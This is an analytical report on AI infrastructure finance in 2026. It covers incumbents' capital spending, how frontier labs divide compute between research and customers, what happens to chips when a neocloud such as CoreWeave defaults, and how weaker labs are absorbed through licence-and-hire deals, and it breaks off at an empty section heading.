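In October 2026, investors responded better to Microsoft, which could fund its own investment, than to Alphabet, Amazon or Meta. Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% to 10% in the hours after its results. Amazon's fell more than 5%, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*, and Meta's fell 7% the day after it reported. Microsoft's shares rose. Its capital spending had come in below its forecast, and ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %* (2026) reported that investors were reassured that it was funding its investment itself.

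Spending was not the only cause. Alphabet's profit was lower than analysts had expected, and its advertising growth had slowed. Amazon's sales also missed forecasts.

A lower share price matters most to a company that sells shares to pay for chips. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter, and Meta is creating a new class of non-voting shares partly to raise capital. But buyers of those shares could not remove Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through his votes. When Meta announced higher investment a year earlier, investors drove its shares down more than 7%, but the company went on to plan nearly twice as much for 2026. Shareholders could probably restrain Amazon or Microsoft more easily, since no founder has comparable control there.

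### Why they might spend anyway

Incumbents have profits that neoclouds and independent labs lack. According to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026), Google Services, which includes search and YouTube, had third-quarter revenue of $96.3 billion and an operating margin of 40.7%, which works out to about $39 billion of operating profit. Meta earned about $23 billion, almost all from advertising, before a legal charge.

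Amazon is more exposed than Google to a fall in cloud demand. Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026) reports that AWS earned 63% of Amazon's operating profit. Amazon's retail and other businesses earned only about $10 billion in the quarter, so they could not fund its data-centre programme through such a fall the way advertising could at Google. Even advertising is an imperfect safeguard, because companies tend to advertise less in a recession.

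Strong credit ratings are a more general defence. All the incumbents still had investment-grade ratings in October, and Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds in the third quarter. Amazon's interest costs more than tripled in a year, to $1.7 billion a quarter, but its operating profit was $28.1 billion. Only a shock much worse than the 2026 squeeze would cut an incumbent off from credit altogether. But the $300 billion gap is large enough that lenders' limits on how much they lend to any one company matter.

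A slump would also make chips and sites cheaper, including those of failed builders. Amazon raised its planned 2026 spending from $200 billion to $220 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive. Much of the increase buys no extra compute, so if prices returned to their old level, Amazon could spend almost a tenth less and still get what it had planned. If equipment prices fell by a tenth, the incumbents could cut spending enough to live within their cash flow and still buy as much equipment. But the saving would be far too small to make up for the loss of 63% annual growth in spending.

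Fear of falling behind could keep an incumbent spending even when the returns look poor. Zuckerberg has described Meta's investment as a way to prepare for "superintelligence", and the board committee that proposed the new shares cited "fierce competition". Meta has a reason to keep up if Google keeps building, but it can cut back without losing its place if the same crash makes Google, Amazon and Microsoft all cut back too.

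### Which incumbents train frontier models?

Money spent by an incumbent does not necessarily produce a frontier model. The four companies use their compute quite differently:

- **Alphabet** trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself. It also rents capacity to Anthropic and other customers.
- **Meta** trains the Muse models and calls Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". It used its data centres mainly for its own products as of July 2026.
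- **Microsoft** has released several lower-cost models of its own, but it mostly rents capacity to others and sells access to models made by OpenAI.
- **Amazon** also mostly rents out capacity and resells other developers' work. The models it highlighted in its third-quarter results came from OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller developers.

Alphabet is therefore the best candidate to keep scaling alone. Its advantage is clearest for the largest training runs, which use only part of its compute. If a $500 million run uses up a tenth of its chips' working life, the chips cost about $5 billion. At the earlier growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, the chips for the largest run would cost about $29 billion in 2028, $69 billion in 2029 and $166 billion in 2030. With a flat budget of $200 billion a year, Alphabet could keep growing its largest runs at that rate until about 2029, but it would have less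 and less compute left for experiments and customers.

Microsoft has more spare cash than Alphabet but depends on OpenAI for its most capable models. If OpenAI could no longer pay for training, Microsoft could keep scaling at the frontier only by paying for OpenAI's research, backing another lab, or building up its own frontier team. Amazon would face a similar choice if Anthropic failed, and Amazon has a far larger gap in its own budget.

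## Would training, research or customer service be cut first?

How much a spending cut slows a lab's progress depends on what the lab cuts. Canceling its next model would slow progress directly, while closing its free chatbot might not slow it at all.

Frontier developers use compute in four main ways. Final training runs produce the models they release. Experiments test ideas, usually at a smaller scale, before a large run. Staff use the lab's own models for their work. For example, Claude models wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The rest of the compute serves customers, some of whom pay nothing.

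### How labs divide their compute

Anthropic's prospectus contains the best recent figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate how much went to free users and how much to everything except customers:

| Anthropic's compute costs, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
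| Free access (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| **Total** | **2.33** | **8.95** |

Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute bill fell from 44% to 27% in a year. It probably rose again in the third quarter, because about half of that quarter's $9.9 billion bill was for short-term capacity bought to meet demand. If all of that capacity served paying customers, their share was at least about half.

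OpenAI's compute spending seems to have shifted towards serving customers too. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving. The estimate relies on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter, and it leaves out Microsoft's cost of running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion for research compute in 2025. It also says the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026 is roughly triple the 2025 total, which would put that total at about $17 billion. If these figures are right, research fell from almost three-quarters of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 to a little over half in 2025.

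Final training runs are a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts their share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3% and 22.6% for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the calculations than of the money.

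### Which chips can switch between uses

Cutting research can protect a lab's service to customers only if its research chips can also run finished models. Anthropic's mostly can. Its prospectus describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports that Anthropic's software spreads work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said in a May 2026 interview that this flexibility took years to build, according to the transcript in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Staff meet daily to divide compute among model development, internal use and customers, according to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026).

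Chips can even switch between training and serving customers within a day. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described how Anthropic used Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres with a million chips. Most of the chips served customers, but Anthropic used some to train models in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity.

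Chips used to serve customers are less useful for the largest training runs. Chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly, which is difficult if they are scattered across many sites. Experiments are easier to fit onto spare chips. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, is also easier to fit because much of the work is running the model, which these chips already do for customers.

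### A 30% cut

Suppose that Anthropic had to cut its bill for the first half of 2026 by 30%, or $2.69 billion. If it protected every customer, including free users, the entire cut would fall on the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, and would remove 45% of it. In general:

share of unprotected compute lost = cut ÷ (1 − protected share)

Research's loss therefore grows quickly as serving customers takes up a larger share of compute. In a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an even split between research and serving as an illustration, according to a summary by the Lifeboat Foundation. With that split, protecting customers from a 30% cut in total compute would reduce research compute by 60%.

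Anthropic could also share out the cut in other ways:

| What Anthropic protects | Paid service | Free access | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | No change | No change | −45% |
| Paying customers, with everything else cut equally | No change | −41% | −41% |
| Paying customers, with free access ended first | No change | −100% | −34% |
| Nothing | −30% | −30% | −30% |
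| Training, research and internal use | −86% | −100% | No change |

The option in the last row would ruin the company, because the company would lose most of its revenue. Anthropic could make a small cut without reducing research, but with costs divided as they were in early 2026, a 30% cut would have to include some research.

Cancelling final training runs wouldn't save enough either. Those runs took up 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If they take up the same share of the $5.93 billion, cancelling all of them would save about $0.6 billion. Anthropic could instead keep every final run and halve its experiments and internal use. Its next model might then arrive on time, but later models would be worse because researchers would have tested fewer ideas.

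### Income now or a better model later

The main reason to expect cuts to research is that serving customers brings in money immediately. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $7 for each dollar of compute it spent on paying customers, and kept about $4.50 after subtracting serving costs, partners' fees and marketing. Cutting a dollar of that compute would therefore leave Anthropic about $4.50 worse off on average, while cutting a dollar of experiments would cost it no revenue that quarter.

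But a lab's income also depends on recent research. Models released in the six months to September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to a passage from its prospectus quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei argued in his February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a lab that stopped training would be profitable for about two months and then obsolete. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research.

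Rao has committed to protecting research. In May he said that Anthropic would always reserve a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even when customers are harder to serve as a result, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A lab that kept to this rule would first restrict free accounts, drop low-margin products and raise prices.

How much a lab could save by ending free access depends on its customers. Free access was at most 7% of Anthropic's compute bill, so ending it would provide less than a quarter of a 30% cut. OpenAI probably has more to save, because most people who use ChatGPT don't pay for it. But some free users later become paying customers, and some would move to a competitor.

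Anthropic's executives made their promises when the company had plenty of money. A lab with three months of cash left has little use for a model that will earn money in a year, so it would probably cut research whatever it had promised. A lab with several years of cash has good reason to protect research, because it will still be in business when the new model is ready. Anthropic's promises are therefore more believable than the same promises would be from OpenAI, which has a shorter runway.

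### What labs did when compute was scarce

Labs have already had to ration compute, but usually because they couldn't get enough chips. The strongest evidence that they protect research comes from Anthropic. It told investors that customers had consistently wanted more compute than it had, yet it spent at least 66% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on training, research and internal use. It could have earned more in those six months by moving some of those chips to paying customers. Podcast Digest infers that Anthropic deliberately limited customers' usage to protect research, which fits these figures.

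The daytime pauses in training at Project Rainier are weak evidence that customers come first. Anthropic was training models at night on chips that customers didn't need then, and it may have had other chips that trained models around the clock.

In the third quarter, Anthropic avoided much of the choice between training, research and customer service by buying expensive short-term computing capacity. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that compute costs rose to 58% of revenue. This helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss, although *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. A lab in a funding freeze might not be able to afford to do the same.

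SpaceX, by contrast, has rented some of its chips to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own Grok models. According to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two groups of data centres. SpaceX may have preferred reliable income to more research, or it may have had more chips than its researchers could use. Either side can cancel the contract, so SpaceX could take the chips back.

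The size of a final training run is a poor measure of how much compute a lab uses for research. In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5, even though its total research compute was growing. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably chose not to scale up the run because that would have taken longer, and it was under strong pressure to release a model.

None of these companies was close to running out of money. The evidence suggests that a lab with plenty of cash will protect much of its research even when customers are waiting, but it is of little use for predicting what a lab that can't pay its bills would do.

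### Existing chips and new ones

A lab couldn't choose freely where to make a 30% cut, because it has already promised to pay for much of its compute. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times. Switching off chips it must pay for anyway would save nothing, so a lab would keep them running and cut spending it hadn't yet committed to.

The easiest cut would be to short-term capacity. If Anthropic had let three-fifths of its short-term compute lapse in the third quarter, it would have cut its total compute bill by 30%. It would have lost a smaller share of its chips, because short-term capacity was unusually expensive. If that capacity cost twice as much per chip as long-term capacity, Anthropic would have lost about 20% of its chips. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company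 was already planning to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. A shock that delayed the new data centres would leave it paying the higher price for longer, or doing without the capacity.

Anthropic would next look for savings in the SpaceX contract, which it can largely cancel from 2027. The contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, so ending it would save far more than closing free accounts. But Anthropic would have to decide whether researchers or customers should lose the chips.

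Anthropic could also lose future chips without deciding to cut anything. It has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of capacity from two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. It pays Nscale only for capacity it receives, and either side can cancel most of the Lambda contract if Lambda doesn't secure a lease for the site in time. If lenders refused to finance the data centres, Anthropic would pay less but would also get less compute than it planned.

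A pause in new building could hurt research as much as a large spending cut. Suppose Anthropic's compute bill stayed at $8.95 billion for another year, while the cost of serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, as it did in the year to the first half of 2026. Serving them would then take about $5.6 billion. With free access unchanged, only $2.8 billion would remain for training, research and internal use, less than half the earlier amount.

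More efficient models would make this problem smaller. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient and partly because its price is lower. But customers tend to use models more when they are cheaper, which offsets some of the saving. Anthropic could also hold down demand by raising prices, though it would risk losing customers to competitors.

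### If customers leave

A fall in demand could initially give researchers more compute. If paying customers' use of Claude had halved in the first half of 2026, that would have freed about $1.2 billion of compute. Anthropic could have used those chips to expand training, research and internal use by a fifth. If it had also needed to make the 30% spending cut while protecting its remaining customers, research would have lost 25% of its compute instead of 45%.

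Amodei described the same trade-off in February. A lab that overestimates demand is unprofitable but has plenty of research compute, while one that underestimates it makes a profit but runs short of chips. Demand for Anthropic's products may be levelling off, according to Understanding AI, in which case the company could end up with more research compute than it can afford.

Halving Anthropic's sales would have freed compute for research, but it would have lost the company about $8 billion of revenue in six months, nearly seven times the value of that compute. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei has said that a lab could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and grew only fivefold. A lab with large savings could use its idle chips to train better models while it waited for customers to return, but one that was nearly out of cash would probably lose access to the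 chips before it could finish.

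## When a cloud provider fails, do its chips keep running?

A neocloud that cannot pay its lenders still has working chips and, usually, customers who want to use them. A default determines who owns the chips and who loses money on them, but the chips stop running only if nobody will pay for electricity and staff, or if a legal dispute keeps them switched off. Sites under construction are at much greater risk because they need new money every month.

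CoreWeave has published enough of its loan agreements to show how a default might unfold.

### Who gets paid first

CoreWeave buys many of its chips with delayed-draw loans, in which lenders commit a sum that CoreWeave draws in instalments as it buys equipment. A separate subsidiary borrows the money and holds the chips. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) describes one such loan, of $8.5 billion, for the equipment behind a single customer contract. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the customer is Meta, with contracts worth at least $19 billion. The lenders have a claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns and on all of its shares, so after a default they could take over the whole subsidiary instead of removing the servers.

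Lenders want more protection when the customers are weaker. The table compares that loan with two later ones, described in CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) and a press release from CoreWeave (2026):

| | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Customers | Meta | Two large companies without investment-grade ratings | A mix of AI, finance and technology companies |
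| Interest above the benchmark rate | 2.25 points | 4.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Does the parent company guarantee repayment? | Only for specified "bad acts" | Yes | Yes |
| Length of loan | 6 years | 5.5 years | About 5 years |

The August loan lasts about two years longer than the average contract backing it, so its lenders are relying on someone still wanting to rent the chips when they are three years old.

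*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of these loan agreements clause by clause. Each deal has its own account for customers' payments, and its lenders take what they are owed before the parent gets anything. At the end of September, the seven loans made up about $17.6 billion of CoreWeave's $47.5 billion of debt. The parent owes most of the rest, including its bonds and its debts to equipment suppliers, which is why the bonds yielded so much more than the loan tied to Meta.

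CoreWeave must repay almost $11 billion of principal in 2027, and Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of it is outside the deal loans. If nobody refinanced that part, the parent company could default even with every chip rented out and every customer paying.

### What customers can cancel

CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, but customers have to pay only for capacity that it makes available. Meta's order of about $21 billion, in a filing reproduced by Equibles, depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it running. Cape Fear Advisors found several ways in which a deal could weaken:

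- OpenAI can end an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and can reclaim fees it paid for services it hasn't received. Meta has a similar right to a refund.
- If CoreWeave breaches a contract badly enough for the customer to leave, the lenders on at least four of the loans can keep all the cash in that deal.
- If a customer negotiates a lower price, at least one loan keeps its old repayment schedule unless the lenders agree to change it. CoreWeave has to find the difference elsewhere.

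A right to a refund is worth much less once CoreWeave is bankrupt. CoreWeave spends much of its customers' advance payments on construction, so OpenAI might have to wait with other creditors for its money. In November, CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. If it defaulted soon afterwards, labs could lose cash as well as compute.

Customers don't always use their right to leave. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2025, when a developer finished a site late, the affected customer accepted a new schedule and CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. The chips still arrived late, and CoreWeave cut its capital spending forecast for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion.

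### From a missed payment to a new owner

Suppose that CoreWeave misses a bond payment in 2027 while its customers are still paying. Under US law, events would probably go roughly as follows:

1. **The default spreads.** The deal loans have cross-default clauses, so missing a payment on certain other debts can put them in default too.
2. **Lenders hold on to the cash.** In the March loan, a bankruptcy of the parent stops the subsidiary from passing surplus cash up to it. The chips keep earning money, but the parent loses income just when it needs it most.
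3. **CoreWeave asks a court for protection.** Under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that covers reorganisation, creditors generally cannot seize assets while the company works out a plan. CoreWeave could keep operating and take out a new loan that ranks ahead of older debts, to pay for wages and electricity.
4. **CoreWeave sorts its contracts.** It would keep profitable ones and drop others, such as a 15-year lease on an empty building. The landlord would then have a claim for damages and a building to fill.
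5. **Creditors take over or sell.** Bondholders might swap their debt for shares in a smaller CoreWeave. Otherwise the court could approve a sale of the company or its parts, perhaps to an incumbent, subject to merger review.

The lenders would have good reasons to cooperate. If they took the chips, they would own servers that sit in a building CoreWeave leases, run on CoreWeave's software and are maintained by its staff. They would need CoreWeave or another operator to keep the service running, since Meta could stop paying if it went down.

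If CoreWeave failed, whether its chips kept running would depend on the cause. If lenders had refused to refinance it, the chips would still have customers and a new owner could take over a working business. If OpenAI had stopped paying, the new owner would have to find another customer for the chips OpenAI had been renting. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* puts OpenAI's commitments to CoreWeave at about $22 billion and Meta's at $35 billion.

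### Nvidia's promise to buy unsold capacity

Nvidia has agreed to buy, until April 2032, any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its customers. Nvidia described the deal as a guarantee that AI computing capacity will be available when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). The deal also protects Nvidia's sales, because a bankrupt customer renting out idle Nvidia chips at very low prices would compete with new ones.

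Nvidia's guarantee may be smaller than it sounds. Spread over the six and a half years from September 2025, $6.3 billion is a little under $1 billion a year. *CoreWeave Faces a $10 Billion Debt Wall as Nvidia Rethinks Its Backing* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CoreWeave expected revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion in 2026, so the guarantee would replace only about 7% of it. But if $6.3 billion isn't a ceiling, Nvidia's exposure grows with every site that CoreWeave opens.

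Either way, the agreement mainly helps finished data centres that lose a tenant. It doesn't refinance CoreWeave's bonds, and Nvidia can't buy capacity from a building that has no power yet. It is least dependable in a demand crash, when Nvidia's own orders would be falling.

### Core Scientific kept mining

Core Scientific, which ran data centres for mining bitcoin, was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy from December 2022 to January 2024. It mined about 13,800 bitcoin for itself in 2023, only about 5% fewer than in 2022. The reorganisation cut its debt by about $400 million, and its existing shareholders kept about 60% of the company.

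Not every machine kept running in the same place. Core Scientific switched off more than 37,000 machines belonging to Celsius, a bankrupt customer that was not paying its electricity bills in full. It also gave the lender NYDIG more than 27,000 of its own machines to settle a $38.6 million debt.

Core Scientific's buildings turned out to be more valuable than its machines, because the power connections it had built for them could also supply AI chips. In June 2024, CoreWeave agreed to rent 200 megawatts of that capacity in 12-year contracts worth about $3.5 billion.

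Core Scientific had two advantages that a failed neocloud might lack. A bitcoin miner can always sell its output, whereas a neocloud has to find customers who want AI compute. The price of bitcoin also more than doubled in 2023, which made it much easier for Core Scientific to reach a deal with its creditors.

### Cheap fibre, few new cables

After the telecoms boom ended in 2001, the companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable lost far more of their value than Core Scientific did. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, reported $22.4 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, and the network went on carrying traffic.

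Tyco, an industrial conglomerate, sold its undersea cable network to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million, after it had cost about $3 billion to build. VSNL could therefore make a profit while charging much less than Tyco would have needed to charge to recover its costs.

Low prices helped people who used the networks but discouraged anyone from building more. Capital spending by US telecoms and cable companies fell from nearly $120 billion in 2000 to less than $60 billion in 2003, and it hadn't returned to its old level ten years later.

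If AI followed the same pattern, surviving labs could rent more compute for the same money in the first year or two. They would later run short of new capacity because few companies had ordered it.

### Half-built sites and cancelled orders

CoreWeave's loans show why construction is easier to stop than a running data centre. Under its newest loan, the lenders pay for at most 70% of each round of equipment spending, so CoreWeave has to find at least $300 million for every $1 billion of equipment. If CoreWeave were bankrupt, it probably couldn't raise that money, even if the lenders were willing to pay their share.

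Lenders generally don't have to advance more money to a borrower in default, and they might not be willing to. CoreWeave had drawn about $4.6 billion of the $8.5 billion March loan by the end of September 2026, leaving $3.9 billion for equipment it had yet to finance. A default then would have left the installed chips running for Meta but put the remaining purchases in doubt.

A half-built site can still be sold if it has a good power connection. Core Scientific was in bankruptcy when it sold an unfinished site in Texas to Celsius. But the new owner of an AI site needs to raise money, agree terms with builders and perhaps find a customer before work can resume. The delay could easily be a year, on top of the one to three years that data centres normally take to build.

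Orders for later years are the easiest to lose because buyers can cancel them without anyone going bankrupt. Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027 to the end of the decade, according to The Daily Upside. That is about 7% of what the four incumbents planned to spend in 2026.

### Chips age faster than fibre

A fibre-optic cable can last for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end, whereas AI chips improve only through better software. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts, but in a passage quoted by *Primary documents*, a wiki about the company, it warns investors that its estimates of the servers' useful life may be wrong.

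Whether to keep a chip running depends on the rent it can earn and the cost of operating it. The purchase price no longer matters, because switching the chip off doesn't recover that money.

CoreWeave's long contracts bring in $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt of capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At $80 per megawatt-hour, running one megawatt all year costs about $0.7 million in electricity. Under its contracts with Core Scientific, CoreWeave pays about $1.5 million a year per megawatt for the building. Electricity and the building therefore cost about $2.2 million, before staff and repairs, or roughly a tenth of what customers pay. A new owner could cut prices drastically and still have good reason to keep fairly new chips running.

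The margin shrinks as the chips age. If rents for old chips fall in line with Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, the result looks like this:

| Age of chips | Yearly rent per megawatt, $ million | Electricity and building, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| New | 20–25 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 9–11 | 2.2 |
| 4 years | 4–5 | 2.2 |
| 6 years | 1.8–2.3 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, chips are worth running for just under six years. If a glut also halved chip rental prices, the limit would be about four years. A data center landlord without another tenant might accept less rent, which would keep the chips running longer. Chip rental prices might also fall more slowly if few people were buying new chips, because the old ones would have less competition. During the boom, these prices sometimes didn't fall at all. Oracle's customers, for example, paid 20% more when they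 renewed contracts for some four-year-old equipment.

Ageing is therefore a stronger objection to the fibre comparison than electricity is. A cable that sits idle for a year during a legal dispute loses little value, but at 49% a year an idle chip loses about a third of its value. Creditors therefore have a strong reason to settle quickly, or at least to keep the chips running while they argue. Even if they do, the cheap compute left by a crash would last for a few years, much less time than cheap fibre did.

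### Gartner's forecast for neoclouds

Gartner's forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds will "cease independent operations" by 2030 rests largely on a gap between revenue and spending, which IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) sets out:

| Gartner's estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion |
| Further spending from 2027 to 2030 | $6 trillion |
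| Revenue that data-centre owners need by 2030 to cover spending, financing and a 12% return | $8.5 trillion |
| Revenue that AI data centres will bring in by then | At most $3.6 trillion |

Neoclouds have no other business to cover a shortfall, so they have to earn a return soon. Gartner expects spending on rented AI infrastructure to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their costs before newer chips replace their current ones.

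The direction is plausible, but the 80% figure is a consultancy's judgement and doesn't follow from the revenue gap alone. The calculation also leaves out what chips bought in 2029 or 2030 would earn after the period ends. Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy* reports that John Lovelock of Gartner told CNBC there was already more computing capacity than demand. That is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave charging more than $40 million per megawatt on short-term contracts, well above its price on long-term ones.

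Even if Gartner is right about how many neoclouds will disappear, most of the chips could stay in use. Lovelock's 80% includes mergers and acquisitions, and the neoclouds that disappear may be mostly small. Gartner also warns that more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure spending could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down lowers a data centre's value in its owner's accounts without shutting it down, although it may make the owner less willing to build another.

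IT Brew's *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy* reported in October that another Gartner analyst, David Smith, expects customers to use more cloud companies. He also said at least one of the largest would need some kind of financial bailout, which Gartner expects by 2028. That looks unlikely for Microsoft or Alphabet, based on their third-quarter accounts. But if one of the largest did need a bailout, failed neoclouds would lose one of their most obvious buyers, and their chips would probably sell for even less.

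## How are weaker labs absorbed, and where do their researchers go?

A failed lab's researchers are free to resign, so creditors can't take them over as they can a failed neocloud's chips. Many of the best would probably leave long before a bankruptcy court approved a sale. Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired a start-up's key people without buying the start-up.

### Three kinds of deal

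| | Who gets the money | What the buyer gets | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full purchase** | The lab's shareholders | The whole company, including its contracts and debts | Nothing |
| **Minority stake with hiring** | The lab or its shareholders | Part-ownership and some key staff | A working company without its former leaders |
| **Licence-and-hire deal** | The lab, through a fee, and the staff, through new pay packages | The right to use the technology, and key staff | A company that still has its technology, customers and debts |

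How a lab is absorbed matters a great deal if it has signed large computing contracts. Suppose OpenAI ran out of money and Meta stepped in. If Meta bought the company, it would also take on OpenAI's $750 billion of compute commitments. If it hired the researchers and licensed the models instead, those commitments would stay with what was left of OpenAI, which would have little hope of meeting them. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would then bear much of the loss, which could push a neocloud such as CoreWeave into default.

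Meta would still have to license the models for a fee it could defend as fair, because a US bankruptcy court can reverse a deal in which an insolvent company gave up assets for too little.

### The main deals of 2024 and 2025

Three of the sellers in the table, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, trained their own large language models. Covariant made software for warehouse robots, Scale AI prepared training data, Windsurf made a coding tool and Groq designed chips.

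| Date | Buyer and seller | Price | Who moved | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | About $650 million | Almost the whole team | Turned to business customers under new managers |
| June 2024 | Amazon, Adept | Not disclosed | The chief executive, other founders and part of the team | Continued as a smaller company selling AI agents |
| August 2024 | Google, Character.AI | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | Kept its chatbot but relied more on other developers' models |
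| August 2024 | Amazon, Covariant | Not disclosed | Three founders and about a quarter of the staff | Continued to serve its customers |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | About $14 billion for a 49% stake | The chief executive and other key staff | Stayed independent but cut about 14% of its staff a month later |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Cognition, another coding start-up, bought the rest within days |
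| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | About $20 billion | The chief executive and other staff | Kept running its cloud service |

The Inflection price comes from PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cleared of Antitrust Concerns by UK Watchdog Over Inflection AI Ties*, and the Scale AI and Windsurf prices come from Inc.'s *Google Poaches Windsurf's Founder as Top AI Talent Chooses a Big Paycheck*. The figures for Character.AI and Groq come from press reports at the time of the deals. Meta bought a minority stake in Scale AI, and the other six deals in the table were licence-and-hire deals.

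### How Microsoft absorbed Inflection

The most detailed public account of such a deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), in which Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, treated the deal as a merger but cleared it.

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. It offered a free chatbot called Pi, and its latest model did fairly well on standard benchmarks. But Pi attracted few users. In February 2024 it ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits, with less than 5% of the total, and was growing more slowly than many competitors. Microsoft, which had already invested in Inflection and lent it money, told the regulator that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for new models.

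The deal had five parts:

1. **A waiver.** Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to give up any legal claims over Microsoft's recruitment of their staff. Microsoft required this before it made any job offers.
2. **Job offers.** Microsoft made an offer to every employee, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
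3. **A licence.** Microsoft paid for the right to use Inflection's technology as it stood on the day of the agreement. Inflection kept ownership and could license the technology to others.
4. **Credit.** Microsoft increased Inflection's existing credit line and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money.
5. **Technical help.** Some of the people who had moved to Microsoft agreed to support Inflection's systems for a transition period.

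The parties had a letter of intent by 1 March and announced the deal on 19 March. A Chapter 11 reorganisation usually takes much longer, as Core Scientific's did.

Microsoft didn't want Pi's users or brand because it already had a chatbot, Copilot. It said it needed the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. If so, much of the $650 million was effectively the price of hiring the team safely. The CMA also noted that AI models quickly become obsolete unless an expert team keeps developing them, so a company's technology may be worth little a year after it loses its team.

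Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters through the deal. Chips that come with a team are valuable because the buyer's own chips are usually in use.

What remained of Inflection appointed a new chief executive on the day of the announcement and concentrated on business customers. In August it said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips. The company survived but no longer tried to keep up with the leading chatbot developers.

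### Were the sellers short of money?

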